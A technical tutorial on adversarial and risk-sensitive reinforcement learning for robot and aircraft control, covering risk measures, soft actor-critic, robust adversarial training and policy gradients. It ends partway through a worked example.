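# Adversarial training of paired reinforcement learning agents for risk-sensitive control

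## Learning to control under risk: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual aim is a high average total reward. Risk-sensitive control also requires the controller to perform acceptably when chance events are unfavourable, or when the system it controls in use differs from the one it trained on. One family of methods trains two learners together for this purpose. The agent is the learner that engineers intend to deploy, and the adversary earns reward by disturbing the agent or by finding unsafe behaviour.

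A controller that earns more reward on average can also fail more often, as an experiment with a walking robot shows. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained several controllers in simulation on flat ground and tested them on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. One controller maximised average reward. A more cautious one also had to keep up its performance in the worst 5% of outcomes. On flat ground both completed every trial, and the average-reward controller earned 1.35 units of reward per second against the cautious controller's 1.05. On a ramp, which neither had encountered in training, the average-reward controller earned 1.18 against 0.95 but succeeded in only 30% of trials against 55%. On turf with soft cones hidden underneath, it earned 1.09 against 1.01 and succeeded in 55% of trials against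 85%. These percentages are rough because each controller had only 15 trials on each terrain, but the pattern is the same on the ramp and the turf.

Average reward combines fast strides and falls into one number, so enough fast strides can offset a fall. Choosing a controller by reward per second alone would therefore favor the one that fails more often. Caution also has a drawback, since the cautious controller could not get up the ramp in 30% of its trials. A third controller, which had to perform well in the worst 25% of outcomes, did best on the ramp, with 70% success and 1.32 units of reward per second.

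### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents it in the form common to most of the literature. A state s describes the system at one moment; for the robot, it contains joint positions, velocities and tilt. An action a is the controller's next command, such as a set of target joint positions. Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′, and a reward r follows each step. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

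A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice it is a neural network, and π_θ denotes the agent's policy with network weights θ. The return adds up the rewards of one episode, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The return R is random because both the policy and the system involve chance. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return and ignores the rest of the distribution, including the risk of very low returns.

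By the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) equals the expected reward of one step plus γ times the expected value of Q at the next state and action. This recursion lets a learner improve its estimate of Q from single steps, without waiting for episodes to end.

### Actor, critic, entropy and distance between policies

An actor-critic method trains two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates Q. The method runs the policy for a while and records each step. It then moves the critic's estimate for each recorded step towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step. Finally, it shifts the actor's probabilities towards actions with high estimated Q, and the cycle repeats.

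Many methods in this field also reward randomness in the policy, measured by its entropy. In a given state, the entropy is H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), summed over actions. For two actions with probability 0.5 each, it is 0.69, the maximum for two actions. It falls to 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero if the policy always picks the same action.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

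KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)].

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise, but unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on their order. Suppose the agent takes a short or a long step with probability 0.5 each, while the adversary takes the long step with probability 0.9. Then KL(agent ‖ adversary) is 0.51 and KL(adversary ‖ agent) is 0.37. If the adversary's probability of a long step rises to 0.99, the values become 1.61 and 0.64. As its probability of a short step approaches zero, KL(agent ‖ adversary) grows without limit, while KL(adversary ‖ agent) approaches about 0.69. A training objective that contains a KL divergence therefore depends heavily on which policy comes first.

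Several adversarial methods build on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses both quantities. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm, which aims to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible. The version described below comes from the same group's follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). The agent maximises the sum of r + α H(π) over the steps of an episode, where the temperature α sets the weight of randomness relative to reward.

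For a fixed critic, the ideal policy in each state gives every action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is the temperature. The actor's update moves π_θ towards this target by reducing KL(π_θ ‖ target). With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the better one gets a probability of 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 0.1. Actions of equal value get equal probability at any temperature. Rewarding randomness in this way is called entropy regularisation.

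Three further devices make the algorithm work with neural networks. A replay buffer stores every transition (s, a, r, s′), and each update draws a random batch from it, so that old experience remains useful after the policy has changed. The algorithm also trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates. The actor's updates favour actions that the critic overrates, so the errors of a single critic bias its estimates upward, and taking the minimum counteracts this bias. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a simulated humanoid with one critic, but found that two made learning significantly faster. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the temperature α automatically, raising it when the policy's average entropy drops below a chosen target and lowering it when the entropy is above the target.

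Reusing data matters on a real walking robot because an untrained policy falls, and too many falls damage the machine. Haarnoja and colleagues taught the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in about two hours of real-world training, or some 400 episodes. After training only on flat ground, it also walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps. The researchers credit the entropy term for this robustness, although the walking trial alone does not separate the effect of that term from the rest of the method.

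### Measures of risk

A risk measure turns the distribution of the return into a single number that reflects its spread or its worst outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a robot has two gaits. The steady gait always yields a return of 8. The fast gait yields 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot falls and the return is −5. The fast gait has the higher mean, so a learner that maximises expected return chooses it.

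| Quantity | Steady gait | Fast gait |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 8.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 20.25 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 8 | 2.5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 8 | −5 |
| Entropic risk, η = 0.01 | 8 | 8.39 |
| Entropic risk, η = 0.1 | 8 | 7.01 |
| Entropic risk, η = 1 | 8 | −2.70 |

Variance is the expected squared deviation of the return from its mean. It is easy to explain to engineers, which is why, according to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), manufacturing and process control still favour objectives that trade mean against variance. But variance counts returns above the mean as heavily as returns below it. Suppose a third gait returns 8 with probability 0.9 and 23 with probability 0.1. It never does worse than the steady gait, yet its variance is 20.25, and a learner that maximises the mean minus 0.1 times the variance scores it at 7.5 and rejects it. A gait that falls at the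 same spot every time has zero variance. Flet-Berliac and Basu (2022) likewise note in *SAAC* that where some states count as errors, even a low-variance policy can carry a large risk of falls or accidents.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst given fraction q of outcomes. For the fast gait the worst 20% consists half of falls and half of good runs, which gives 2.5. At q = 1 CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as q shrinks it approaches the worst case. An equivalent formula makes it possible to estimate CVaR from sampled episodes without sorting them:

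CVaR_q(R) = max over c of { c − E[max(c − R, 0)] / q }.

Here c is a threshold, and the formula subtracts a penalty for shortfalls below it. With q = 0.2 and c = 10, the fast gait falls short by 15 in a tenth of cases, so the result is 10 − 1.5/0.2 = 2.5, as before.

*RCSP* (2026), a work on robot navigation among moving obstacles, defends CVaR as a compromise between averaging over simulated futures and considering only the worst one. An average can hide the rare dangerous futures, while considering only the worst makes the robot brake, hesitate and take needless detours. In learning, however, CVaR with a small q discards most of the data. At q = 0.05, only one episode in twenty falls in the tail.

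Entropic risk weighs the whole distribution, but the bad end more. With a coefficient η > 0 that sets the aversion to risk, it is

−(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηR)].

The exponential makes low returns dominate the expectation, and this effect strengthens as η increases. As η approaches zero the measure approaches the mean, and as η grows it approaches the worst outcome. In the table, the fast gait still scores higher at η = 0.01 but scores lower at η = 0.1. For small η the measure is approximately the mean minus η/2 times the variance. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) use this expansion in *Beyond Expectation* to argue that mean-variance methods capture only the limit of very slight risk aversion. In the example, the approximation gets worse as η grows. It gives 8.40 at η = 0.01, which is almost exactly right, but 7.49 instead of 7.01 at η = 0.1, and −1.6 instead of −2.7 at η = 1.

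Entropic risk is attractive mainly because it fits the Bellman equation. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) stresses that no other common risk measure does, and that optimising CVaR over a sequence of decisions remains hard. According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general assumptions, a measure that depends only on the distribution of the return and can be calculated step by step must be entropic or one of its two limits, the mean and the worst case. With discounting, an exact calculation must multiply η by γ at each further step into the future. Jonnalagadda and colleagues instead hold η fixed, so they solve a related problem whose answer differs little when risk aversion is slight.

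### Constraints and the Lagrangian penalty

A designer can also put a limit on risk rather than include it in the objective. The problem is then to maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C is a cost, such as the number of falls in an episode, and d is the limit. When the constraint is on the CVaR of the return, the limit is a floor, since a higher CVaR is better. Zeng and Dixit trained the cautious Go2 controllers this way, maximising average return while requiring CVaR to stay above a floor that changed during training.

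The common way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The policy is trained to maximise L. Meanwhile, the algorithm raises the multiplier λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. A larger λ gives the cost more weight in L, from none at λ = 0 to almost all of it when λ is very large.

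The two gaits show why this process can oscillate. Suppose the limit is 0.05 falls per episode. The fast gait averages 0.1 falls and earns 0.5 more return than the steady one, so the two are equally good when the multiplier λ is 5. Below 5 the best policy is always the fast gait, which breaks the limit, and above 5 it is always the steady gait, which leaves the allowed falls unused. The best policy that meets the limit chooses between the gaits with equal probability, but a multiplier that keeps crossing 5 swings the policy from one gait to the other. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report oscillation and frequent violations of this kind in existing Lagrangian methods. They attribute these problems to sensitivity to parameters and a lag between the violation and the correction, and their own controller for the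 multiplier cut violations by up to 74%.

Even a perfect solution satisfies such a limit only on average. A policy that falls in one episode out of twenty meets it exactly.

### Robustness, risk aversion and safety limits

The word "safe" covers three different aims in this literature, and a method that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

Robustness concerns changes in the dynamics. The designer does not know the true transition probabilities, only a set U that should contain them, and looks for the policy π that maximises the minimum expected return over all P in U. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that learns to walk on carpet and must later walk on ice.

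In risk-averse control, the designer assumes the dynamics are known and guards against bad random outcomes under them. For example, a robot's designer who knows that the robot will slip on one step in a thousand uses that single model and maximises the CVaR or entropic risk of the return rather than its mean.

A safety limit is a rule by which the designer forbids or limits particular events, such as the torso touching the ground, regardless of the reward they might bring.

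In a simulator with no randomness and the wrong friction, a fixed sequence of actions gives the same return every time, so the CVaR of the return equals its mean and a risk-averse learner has no unlucky outcomes to avoid. The resulting policy may still fall immediately on the real floor. A policy can also keep falls within a limit while its walking speed, and therefore its return, varies widely.

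In practice, risk aversion and robustness to changed dynamics overlap. When a designer trains on a random mixture of frictions and masses, the dynamics become another source of chance, so a risk-averse agent also guards against unfavourable dynamics. Pinto and colleagues take this view. They call optimizing the average over such a mixture risk-neutral, and optimize for its worst fraction instead. The two aims are also linked mathematically, because many risk measures amount to a worst case over altered probabilities. How far risk-averse training protects against later changes has to be tested. Zeng and Dixit tested their controllers in eight altered simulations. The most cautious controller achieved nearly twice the average return of the ordinary one under drifting sensor noise or delayed commands, but the ordinary controller did better with changed motor gains or a tilted floor.

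### Markov games

A Markov game extends the decision process to two players. Both observe the state, each chooses an action, and the next state and the rewards depend on both actions. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

In such a game, the agent can guarantee itself the maximum over its own policies of the minimum payoff over the adversary's policies. The minimax equilibrium is a pair of policies at which this value equals the minimum over the adversary's policies of the maximum over the agent's, so neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The equilibrium often requires randomized policies. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and an adversary decides which is which. An agent that always picks the same action cannot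 guarantee more than 0, while one that picks each with probability ½ guarantees an average of ½ per round. No policy guarantees more in a single round.

The same example shows how a robust decision problem differs from a game against an adversary that acts at every step. In the basic robust problem, the adversary fixes the dynamics once, before the episode begins. An agent with memory can then randomise in the first round, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees a return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory. If the adversary can choose new dynamics in every round, memory gives no advantage and the guaranteed return falls to 2.37. Training against an adversary that reacts at each step therefore prepares an agent for harsher conditions than a fixed but unknown friction.

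In a non-zero-sum game, the two players' objectives are not exact opposites. Flet-Berliac and Basu set up safe learning this way. Their adversary maximises an estimate of risk, such as the discounted count of broken constraints, while the agent maximises its own value minus a multiple of the adversary's. An adversary rewarded for making a robot fall gains nothing by merely slowing it down. The natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies at which neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives the agent the same expected return, and the agent's equilibrium policy guarantees at least that return against any opponent in the game. Neither property holds in general for non-zero-sum games, which may have several equilibria with different returns for the agent, and where a policy that does well against the adversary from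 training may do badly against another.

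## Training an agent against a learned adversary

The idea of preparing a controller for an opponent comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that deals with errors in the designer's model. Suppose a model predicts that a motor command will move a cart 10 cm, but friction lets the real cart move only 8 cm. The result is the same as if the model were right and somebody had pushed the cart back 2 cm. In H-infinity control, engineers therefore treat a modelling error as a disturbance and design the controller for the most harmful disturbance an opponent could choose. Random noise would be a poor substitute because modelling errors follow a pattern, as when friction always opposes the motion.

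No controller can withstand an opponent with unlimited force, so H-infinity control requires only that the error be at most g times as large as the disturbance, whatever the disturbance. If a controller meets this condition, the real system stays stable under any mismatch with the model that feeds back less than 1/g units of disturbance per unit of error.

Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this scheme into reinforcement learning, first in a conference paper in 2000 and then in a journal article in 2005. The 2000 version adds a second learner, the disturber, which applies a disturbance w to the system. The agent maximises, and the disturber minimises, the sum over time of

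r + g²w².

The second term penalizes the disturber for every push. If a push of size w reduces the agent's future reward by cw, the disturber's best choice is w = c/(2g²), so halving g makes the push four times as strong. If g is too small, the problem has no solution.

The agent and the disturber learn at the same time and share one critic. Both add small random variations to their outputs. The agent shifts towards variations that led to more reward than the critic predicted, and the disturber towards those that led to less. Morimoto and Doya first tried this on a simplified linear pendulum, where the learned policies came close to the exact solution given by H-infinity theory. They then trained a controller with a disturber to swing up a simulated pendulum of 1 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.01. When they raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, this controller still swung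 the pendulum upright, while one trained without a disturber failed. On the original pendulum, however, the robust controller needed more swings than the ordinary one, so its robustness came with a loss of performance. These results are limited evidence because they include only one altered pendulum.

### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks in 2017 as Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL). They argued that a designer cannot list every way a simulator may differ from the real world, but that many of these differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the points of contact that opposes motion. An agent that has learned to withstand well-aimed forces should therefore also cope with altered friction or mass.

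RARL is a zero-sum Markov game between an agent and an adversary. At each time step, the agent samples a motor command a from its policy π_θ, and the adversary samples a force a′ from its policy π_ω. The simulator applies both, and the agent receives reward r while the adversary receives −r.

Computing the equilibrium of such a game directly would take time that grows exponentially with the number of actions. RARL instead freezes one policy while it trains the other. To an agent that faces a frozen adversary, the adversary's forces are simply part of the dynamics, and any standard learning algorithm applies. In plain pseudocode:

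```
start with random agent weights θ and adversary weights ω
repeat N times:
    repeat N_agent times:            # adversary frozen
        run episodes with both policies
        keep the states, the agent's actions and the rewards r
        update θ to raise the agent's expected return
    repeat N_adversary times:        # agent frozen
        run episodes with both policies
        keep the states, the adversary's actions and the rewards −r
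        update ω to raise the adversary's expected return
return θ and ω
```

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent trained against a fixed adversary could adapt to that adversary's strategy and remain weak against others. Alternating between training the agent and training the adversary is not guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium, and it can be unstable in practice.

The adversary in RARL pushes on the robot's body instead of sharing the agent's motors. Pinto and colleagues applied these forces where they expected each robot to be vulnerable: the foot of the one-legged Hopper, both feet of the two-legged Walker2d, and the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The designer controls the adversary's strength by setting a maximum force. If the maximum is zero, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is very large, the agent cannot do the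 task at all and learns nothing useful. Pinto and colleagues also link the maximum force to CVaR, reasoning that a stronger adversary makes the agent optimise for a smaller fraction of bad outcomes.

The learned forces made physical sense. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart moved fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go faster to stay under the pole and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the agent could have countered it by slowing down. Against Hopper, the adversary pushed backwards while the robot was in the air and upwards when the robot landed, which reduced the foot's grip.

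### The tests of 2017

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm of the time that limits how far each update can change the policy. RARL itself used TRPO to update both of its players. For each of five simulated tasks, the researchers trained 50 policies per method from different random seeds. The table gives the average return of each method's best policy, tested without any disturbance.

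| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

RARL's best policy was 7% better than TRPO's on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, about 1% worse on Hopper and Swimmer, and equal on the easy pendulum task. Averaged over all 50 seeds, RARL did better on every task except the pendulum, where the two were similar. On Hopper, its results also varied much less from seed to seed. A good TRPO run did about as well as RARL on Hopper and Swimmer, so RARL's advantage on those tasks was that fewer training runs went wrong.

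The researchers then changed the robots after training. They varied the mass of the torso (or of the pole, in the pendulum task), then the friction, and then both together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. When the friction differed from its training value, TRPO's returns dropped sharply and RARL's dropped less. RARL also earned more for most combinations of mass and friction. In a further test, the researchers froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's agents again did better, but this test was the closest to their training, in which they had already faced adversaries of the same kind.

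Two features of the design favour RARL. Its adversary needs its own episodes, so RARL used more simulated experience for the same number of training iterations. More importantly, the TRPO agents were trained without disturbances. The comparison shows that training with disturbances helps, but it cannot show whether random disturbances would work as well as those from a learned adversary.

### Learned and random disturbances on a fixed-wing aircraft

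A later study made the missing comparison. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) used RARL to train a controller for a 4.9 kg uncrewed aircraft with a 2.1 m wingspan. In a detailed simulation, the aircraft had to follow figure-eight paths with noisy sensors in gusty winds of 3 to 7 m/s. The agent adjusted the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. The adversary altered six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the forces and turning moments that the air exerts on the aircraft. Limits taken from flight data capped the size of each alteration and how much it could change between 0.04-second steps.

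For comparison, the researchers trained other controllers with random alterations under the same limits. Both kinds of controller learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. Each setting produced four policies, and each policy flew 1,000 test trials. In these trials, an adversary that none of the tested agents had met altered the coefficients. It had trained against a separate controller.

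| Training | Iterations | Mean path error (m) | Maximum path error (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

The maximum error here is the largest deviation in a trial, averaged over trials. Adversarial training gave the worst tracking after 100 iterations, so a designer with little computing time would have done better with random alterations. After 500 iterations, adversarial training gave the best tracking. Marquis and colleagues suspect that the agents had not converged at 100 iterations because they had to learn to fly against an opponent that was also learning.

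After 500 iterations, the adversarially trained policies outperformed the others mainly by avoiding large errors. All four had a lower maximum error (5.8 to 6.8 m) than any of the eight randomly trained policies (6.9 to 10.7 m). The mean errors of the two groups overlapped slightly. The single worst deviations rarely exceeded 15 m in the adversarially trained group but reached about 25 m in every other group. However, the trials tested only adversarial alterations, the condition that adversarial training prepares policies for.

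The researchers also trained one controller adversarially for 1,000 iterations and compared it with a conventional controller designed from the aircraft's equations. The learned controller's mean error was 2.29 m under random alterations and 2.77 m under adversarial ones, compared with 4.98 m and 5.96 m for the conventional controller. The learned controller also used slightly less control effort. This comparison shows what the whole learning procedure can achieve on this aircraft, but it does not isolate the adversary's contribution, because no randomly trained controller received 1,000 iterations. All the flights were simulated, and Marquis and colleagues caution that a different formulation or tuning could change the results.

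In an example flight, the adversary held the coefficients near their limits most of the time, because its reward did not penalize this. It switched to rapid oscillation when the aircraft went from a turn to straight flight, possibly because the controllers are more vulnerable at that point. The designer's limits therefore largely determine what the agent trains against.

### Where the adversary can act

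Forces and altered coefficients are two of several channels through which an adversary can act. Others are the agent's commands and its observations.

| Channel | What changes at each step | What it models | Limit on the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on the body | The adversary pushes at chosen points | Pushes, friction, contact errors | Maximum force |
| Physical coefficients | The adversary shifts terms in the equations of motion | Errors in the model | Size and rate of the shift |
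| Mixed actions | The system executes (1−δ)a + δa′ | A steady opposing force, a changed mass | The share δ |
| Replaced actions | The system executes a′ with probability δ, otherwise a | Sudden pushes, brief loss of control | The probability δ |
| False observations | The agent sees s̃ in place of s | Sensor errors, deliberate deception | Largest distance between s̃ and s |

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduced the two versions in which the adversary interferes with the agent's actions. Suppose the agent commands a torque of 0.5 and the adversary chooses −1, with δ = 0.1. Under mixing, the motor always applies 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. Under replacement, it applies 0.5 in nine steps out of ten on average, and −1 in the other. The average torque is the same, but mixing reduces the torque slightly at every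 step, while replacement occasionally reverses it abruptly.

Tessler and colleagues proved that some fixed, non-random policy is always optimal under replacement, whereas the best policy under mixing may have to be random. A single decision illustrates the difference when actions lie between −1 and 1, the reward is the distance of the executed action from zero, and δ = 0.5. Under mixing, the adversary can cancel any fixed action by choosing its opposite, leaving a reward of zero. An agent that chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability guarantees itself an average of 0.5, whatever the adversary does. Under replacement, the two actions never combine, so the agent can guarantee the same average by always choosing 1.

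When the adversary interferes with actions, the designer does not have to specify which dynamics are possible, because the single number δ determines them implicitly. However, this approach covers a narrower range of threats. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, point out that mixing covers only those changes in the dynamics that a change of action could imitate. A robot with motors only in its leg joints cannot reproduce a sideways shove to its torso, so an adversary that shares those motors cannot prepare it for one. The adversary also cannot reproduce changes in lighting or in the appearance of objects.

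### Results of action-robust training

Tessler and colleagues proved that an idealised version of their procedure converges to the equilibrium under replacement. This version computes the agent's exact best reply to the current adversary, then moves the adversary a step towards its most harmful policy. The guarantee does not apply with neural networks, so the practical algorithm is a heuristic. It builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state. The agent received ten updates for each adversary update under replacement, and one under mixing.

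The researchers chose these settings on Hopper and then applied them to the other simulated robots. They tested the agents without an adversary, but with body masses not used in training. On most robots both versions beat ordinary DDPG, even at the original mass. Replacement worked best with δ between 0.1 and 0.15, while mixing gave erratic results as the settings changed. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent made the policies worse, although in theory the order of optimisation should not matter under replacement. On InvertedPendulum the agent trained with replacement did worse than ordinary DDPG, perhaps because an adversary that sometimes takes control makes the pole nearly impossible to balance.

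Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the adversary's effect on the experience collected or on the updates. They let the agent act alone while collecting experience and used the adversary only to calculate the updates. Most of the gain remained under mixing, but none did under replacement, so agents trained with replacement needed to experience the adversary's interventions. Part of the benefit may come from exploration, since these agents beat the baseline in the original setup even when the researchers added no separate exploratory noise.

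A more recent method dispenses with the trained adversary. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, consider an opponent that adds a perturbation d to the action, with no component of d larger than ε. Besides the usual critic they train a second one, Q_adv, which assumes the worst perturbation at every future step. Its target is

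r + γ min over d of Q_adv(s′, a′ + d).

A few gradient steps on this critic find an approximately worst d, so the method needs no extra episodes to train an opponent. The agent then maximises a weighted average of the two critics. When the two critics' gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each before the update.

Nie and colleagues tested this on TD3, an improved successor to DDPG, with at least ten seeds per method. Each cell of the table gives the return without attack, then the return under the strongest of four attacks. For the methods of Tessler and colleagues, the table shows whichever version scored higher.

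| Task | Ordinary TD3 | TD3 with random noise | Mixed or replaced actions | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |

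The worst-case critic came first in every cell, but its lead under the strongest attack was often small. On Walker2d it beat training with random noise by 108 points, with standard errors above 300 for both methods. The lead was larger on Ant, a four-legged robot, where training with random noise already recovered much of the performance that ordinary TD3 had lost.

The results for mixed and replaced actions contradict the earlier report that these methods improve performance even without disturbances. Here they reduced the undisturbed return by 87% on Ant and 85% on HalfCheetah, but by only 9% on Hopper. Tessler and colleagues tuned their settings on Hopper, so sensitivity to tuning may explain part of the disagreement. The baseline here is also stronger, TD3 rather than DDPG. The gains reported in 2019 do not carry over reliably to other implementations.

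### False observations

An adversary can falsify an agent's observations without changing its body or motors. The true state is s, but the agent sees s̃ and acts on it. The adversary can only shift each measurement within a small range around its true value. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a traveller who must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog. Robustness to bad observations can therefore require a different plan as well as steadier reactions.

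An earlier method applied RARL's alternating scheme to this channel, with one learner falsifying observations and another acting on them. Because each learner needs its own episodes, training took about twice as many steps. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by using the agent's own critic to find the adversary's best move. A false observation is harmful if it leads the agent to an action with a low critic value in the true state. One version of their method uses gradient steps to search for the most harmful observation. The other trains a network that assigns higher probability to false observations that result in lower value for the agent.

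Both versions use soft actor-critic, and the trained agents were tested against a range of attacks. On HalfCheetah, ordinary soft actor-critic had a return of 10,985 with correct observations and −51 under the worst attack. After the same one million steps, the gradient-search version, combined with a penalty on abrupt changes in the policy, had returns of 6,027 with correct observations and 4,647 under the worst attack. The older alternating method reached 5,082 and 3,504 after ten million steps. The gradient-search version's protection against false observations reduced the return in normal operation by 45%, which is worthwhile only if such errors are likely.

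A learned or computed adversary was not always the best defence. On Walker2d, soft actor-critic with only the penalty on abrupt changes had a return of 5,180 under the worst attack, compared with 4,981 for the better of the two new versions. On Ant, PPO with a similar penalty had a return of 3,196, compared with 2,757, although it trained for ten million steps instead of three million. On Hopper, ordinary soft actor-critic lost only 7% of its return under the worst attack, so training against an adversary had little room to improve the result.

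## Policy gradients for the agent and the adversary

Both players improve their policies by following policy gradients, which give the rate at which the expected return changes with each network weight. Neither player has access to the transition probabilities, so each has to estimate its gradient from recorded episodes. We write b for the adversary's action, and a′ and b′ for the two players' actions at the next step.

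### From trajectory probability to gradient

A trajectory τ is the full record of one episode: s₀, a₀, b₀, s₁, a₁, b₁ and so on. Both players see the state and then act independently, so the probability of a trajectory is a product:

p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × ∏ π_θ(a_t | s_t) π_ω(b_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, b_t),

where ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state and the product runs over time steps t. The agent's expected return is J(θ, ω) = Σ p(τ) R(τ), summed over all trajectories. Hold the adversary's weights ω fixed. The return of a given trajectory does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

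∇_θ J = Σ ∇_θ p(τ) R(τ).

Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because ∇_θ p(τ) is not a probability. The identity ∇p = p ∇ln p turns the sum into an average over trajectories:

∇_θ J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇_θ ln p(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇_θ ln p(τ)].

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln p(τ) = ln ρ(s₀) + Σ_t [ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) + ln π_ω(b_t | s_t) + ln P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, b_t)].

Only the terms ln π_θ contain θ. The gradients of all the others are zero, which leaves

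∇_θ J = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∇_θ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t)].

The formula no longer contains the unknown dynamics or the adversary's policy. Both still affect the result, because they determine which states and rewards occur in the episodes. The agent samples their effect by running the system, so it needs no equation for either. The vector ∇_θ ln π_θ(a | s) is called the score, so this estimator is called the score-function gradient.

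One refinement makes it less noisy. In any state, the score averages to zero over the agent's actions, because Σ π_θ ∇_θ ln π_θ = ∇_θ Σ π_θ = ∇_θ 1 = 0. Rewards earned before step t therefore contribute nothing, on average, when multiplied by the score at step t. Only later rewards remain, and given the state and both actions their expected discounted sum is γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t, b_t). Hence

∇_θ J = E[Σ_t γᵗ ∇_θ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) Q(s_t, a_t, b_t)].

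For the same reason, an algorithm may subtract the state's value V(s_t) from Q without changing the average gradient. The difference is called the advantage, and PPO and TRPO use estimates of it.

In a zero-sum game the adversary maximises −J. The derivation is the same with ω in place of θ, and the gradient of its objective is

−∇_ω J = −E[Σ_t γᵗ ∇_ω ln π_ω(b_t | s_t) Q(s_t, a_t, b_t)].

One batch of episodes can therefore be used to estimate both gradients. In a non-zero-sum game, the adversary's gradient uses a critic for its own reward instead of −Q. Each formula treats the other player's weights as constants, so it leaves out how the other player will respond. Some methods in the next section include that response.

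### One step by hand

Suppose a robot takes either a long or a short step while an adversary pushes it from behind or from the front. The game has one state and lasts one round. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Push from behind | Push from the front |
|---|---|---|
| Long step | 4 | 0 |
| Short step | 1 | 2 |

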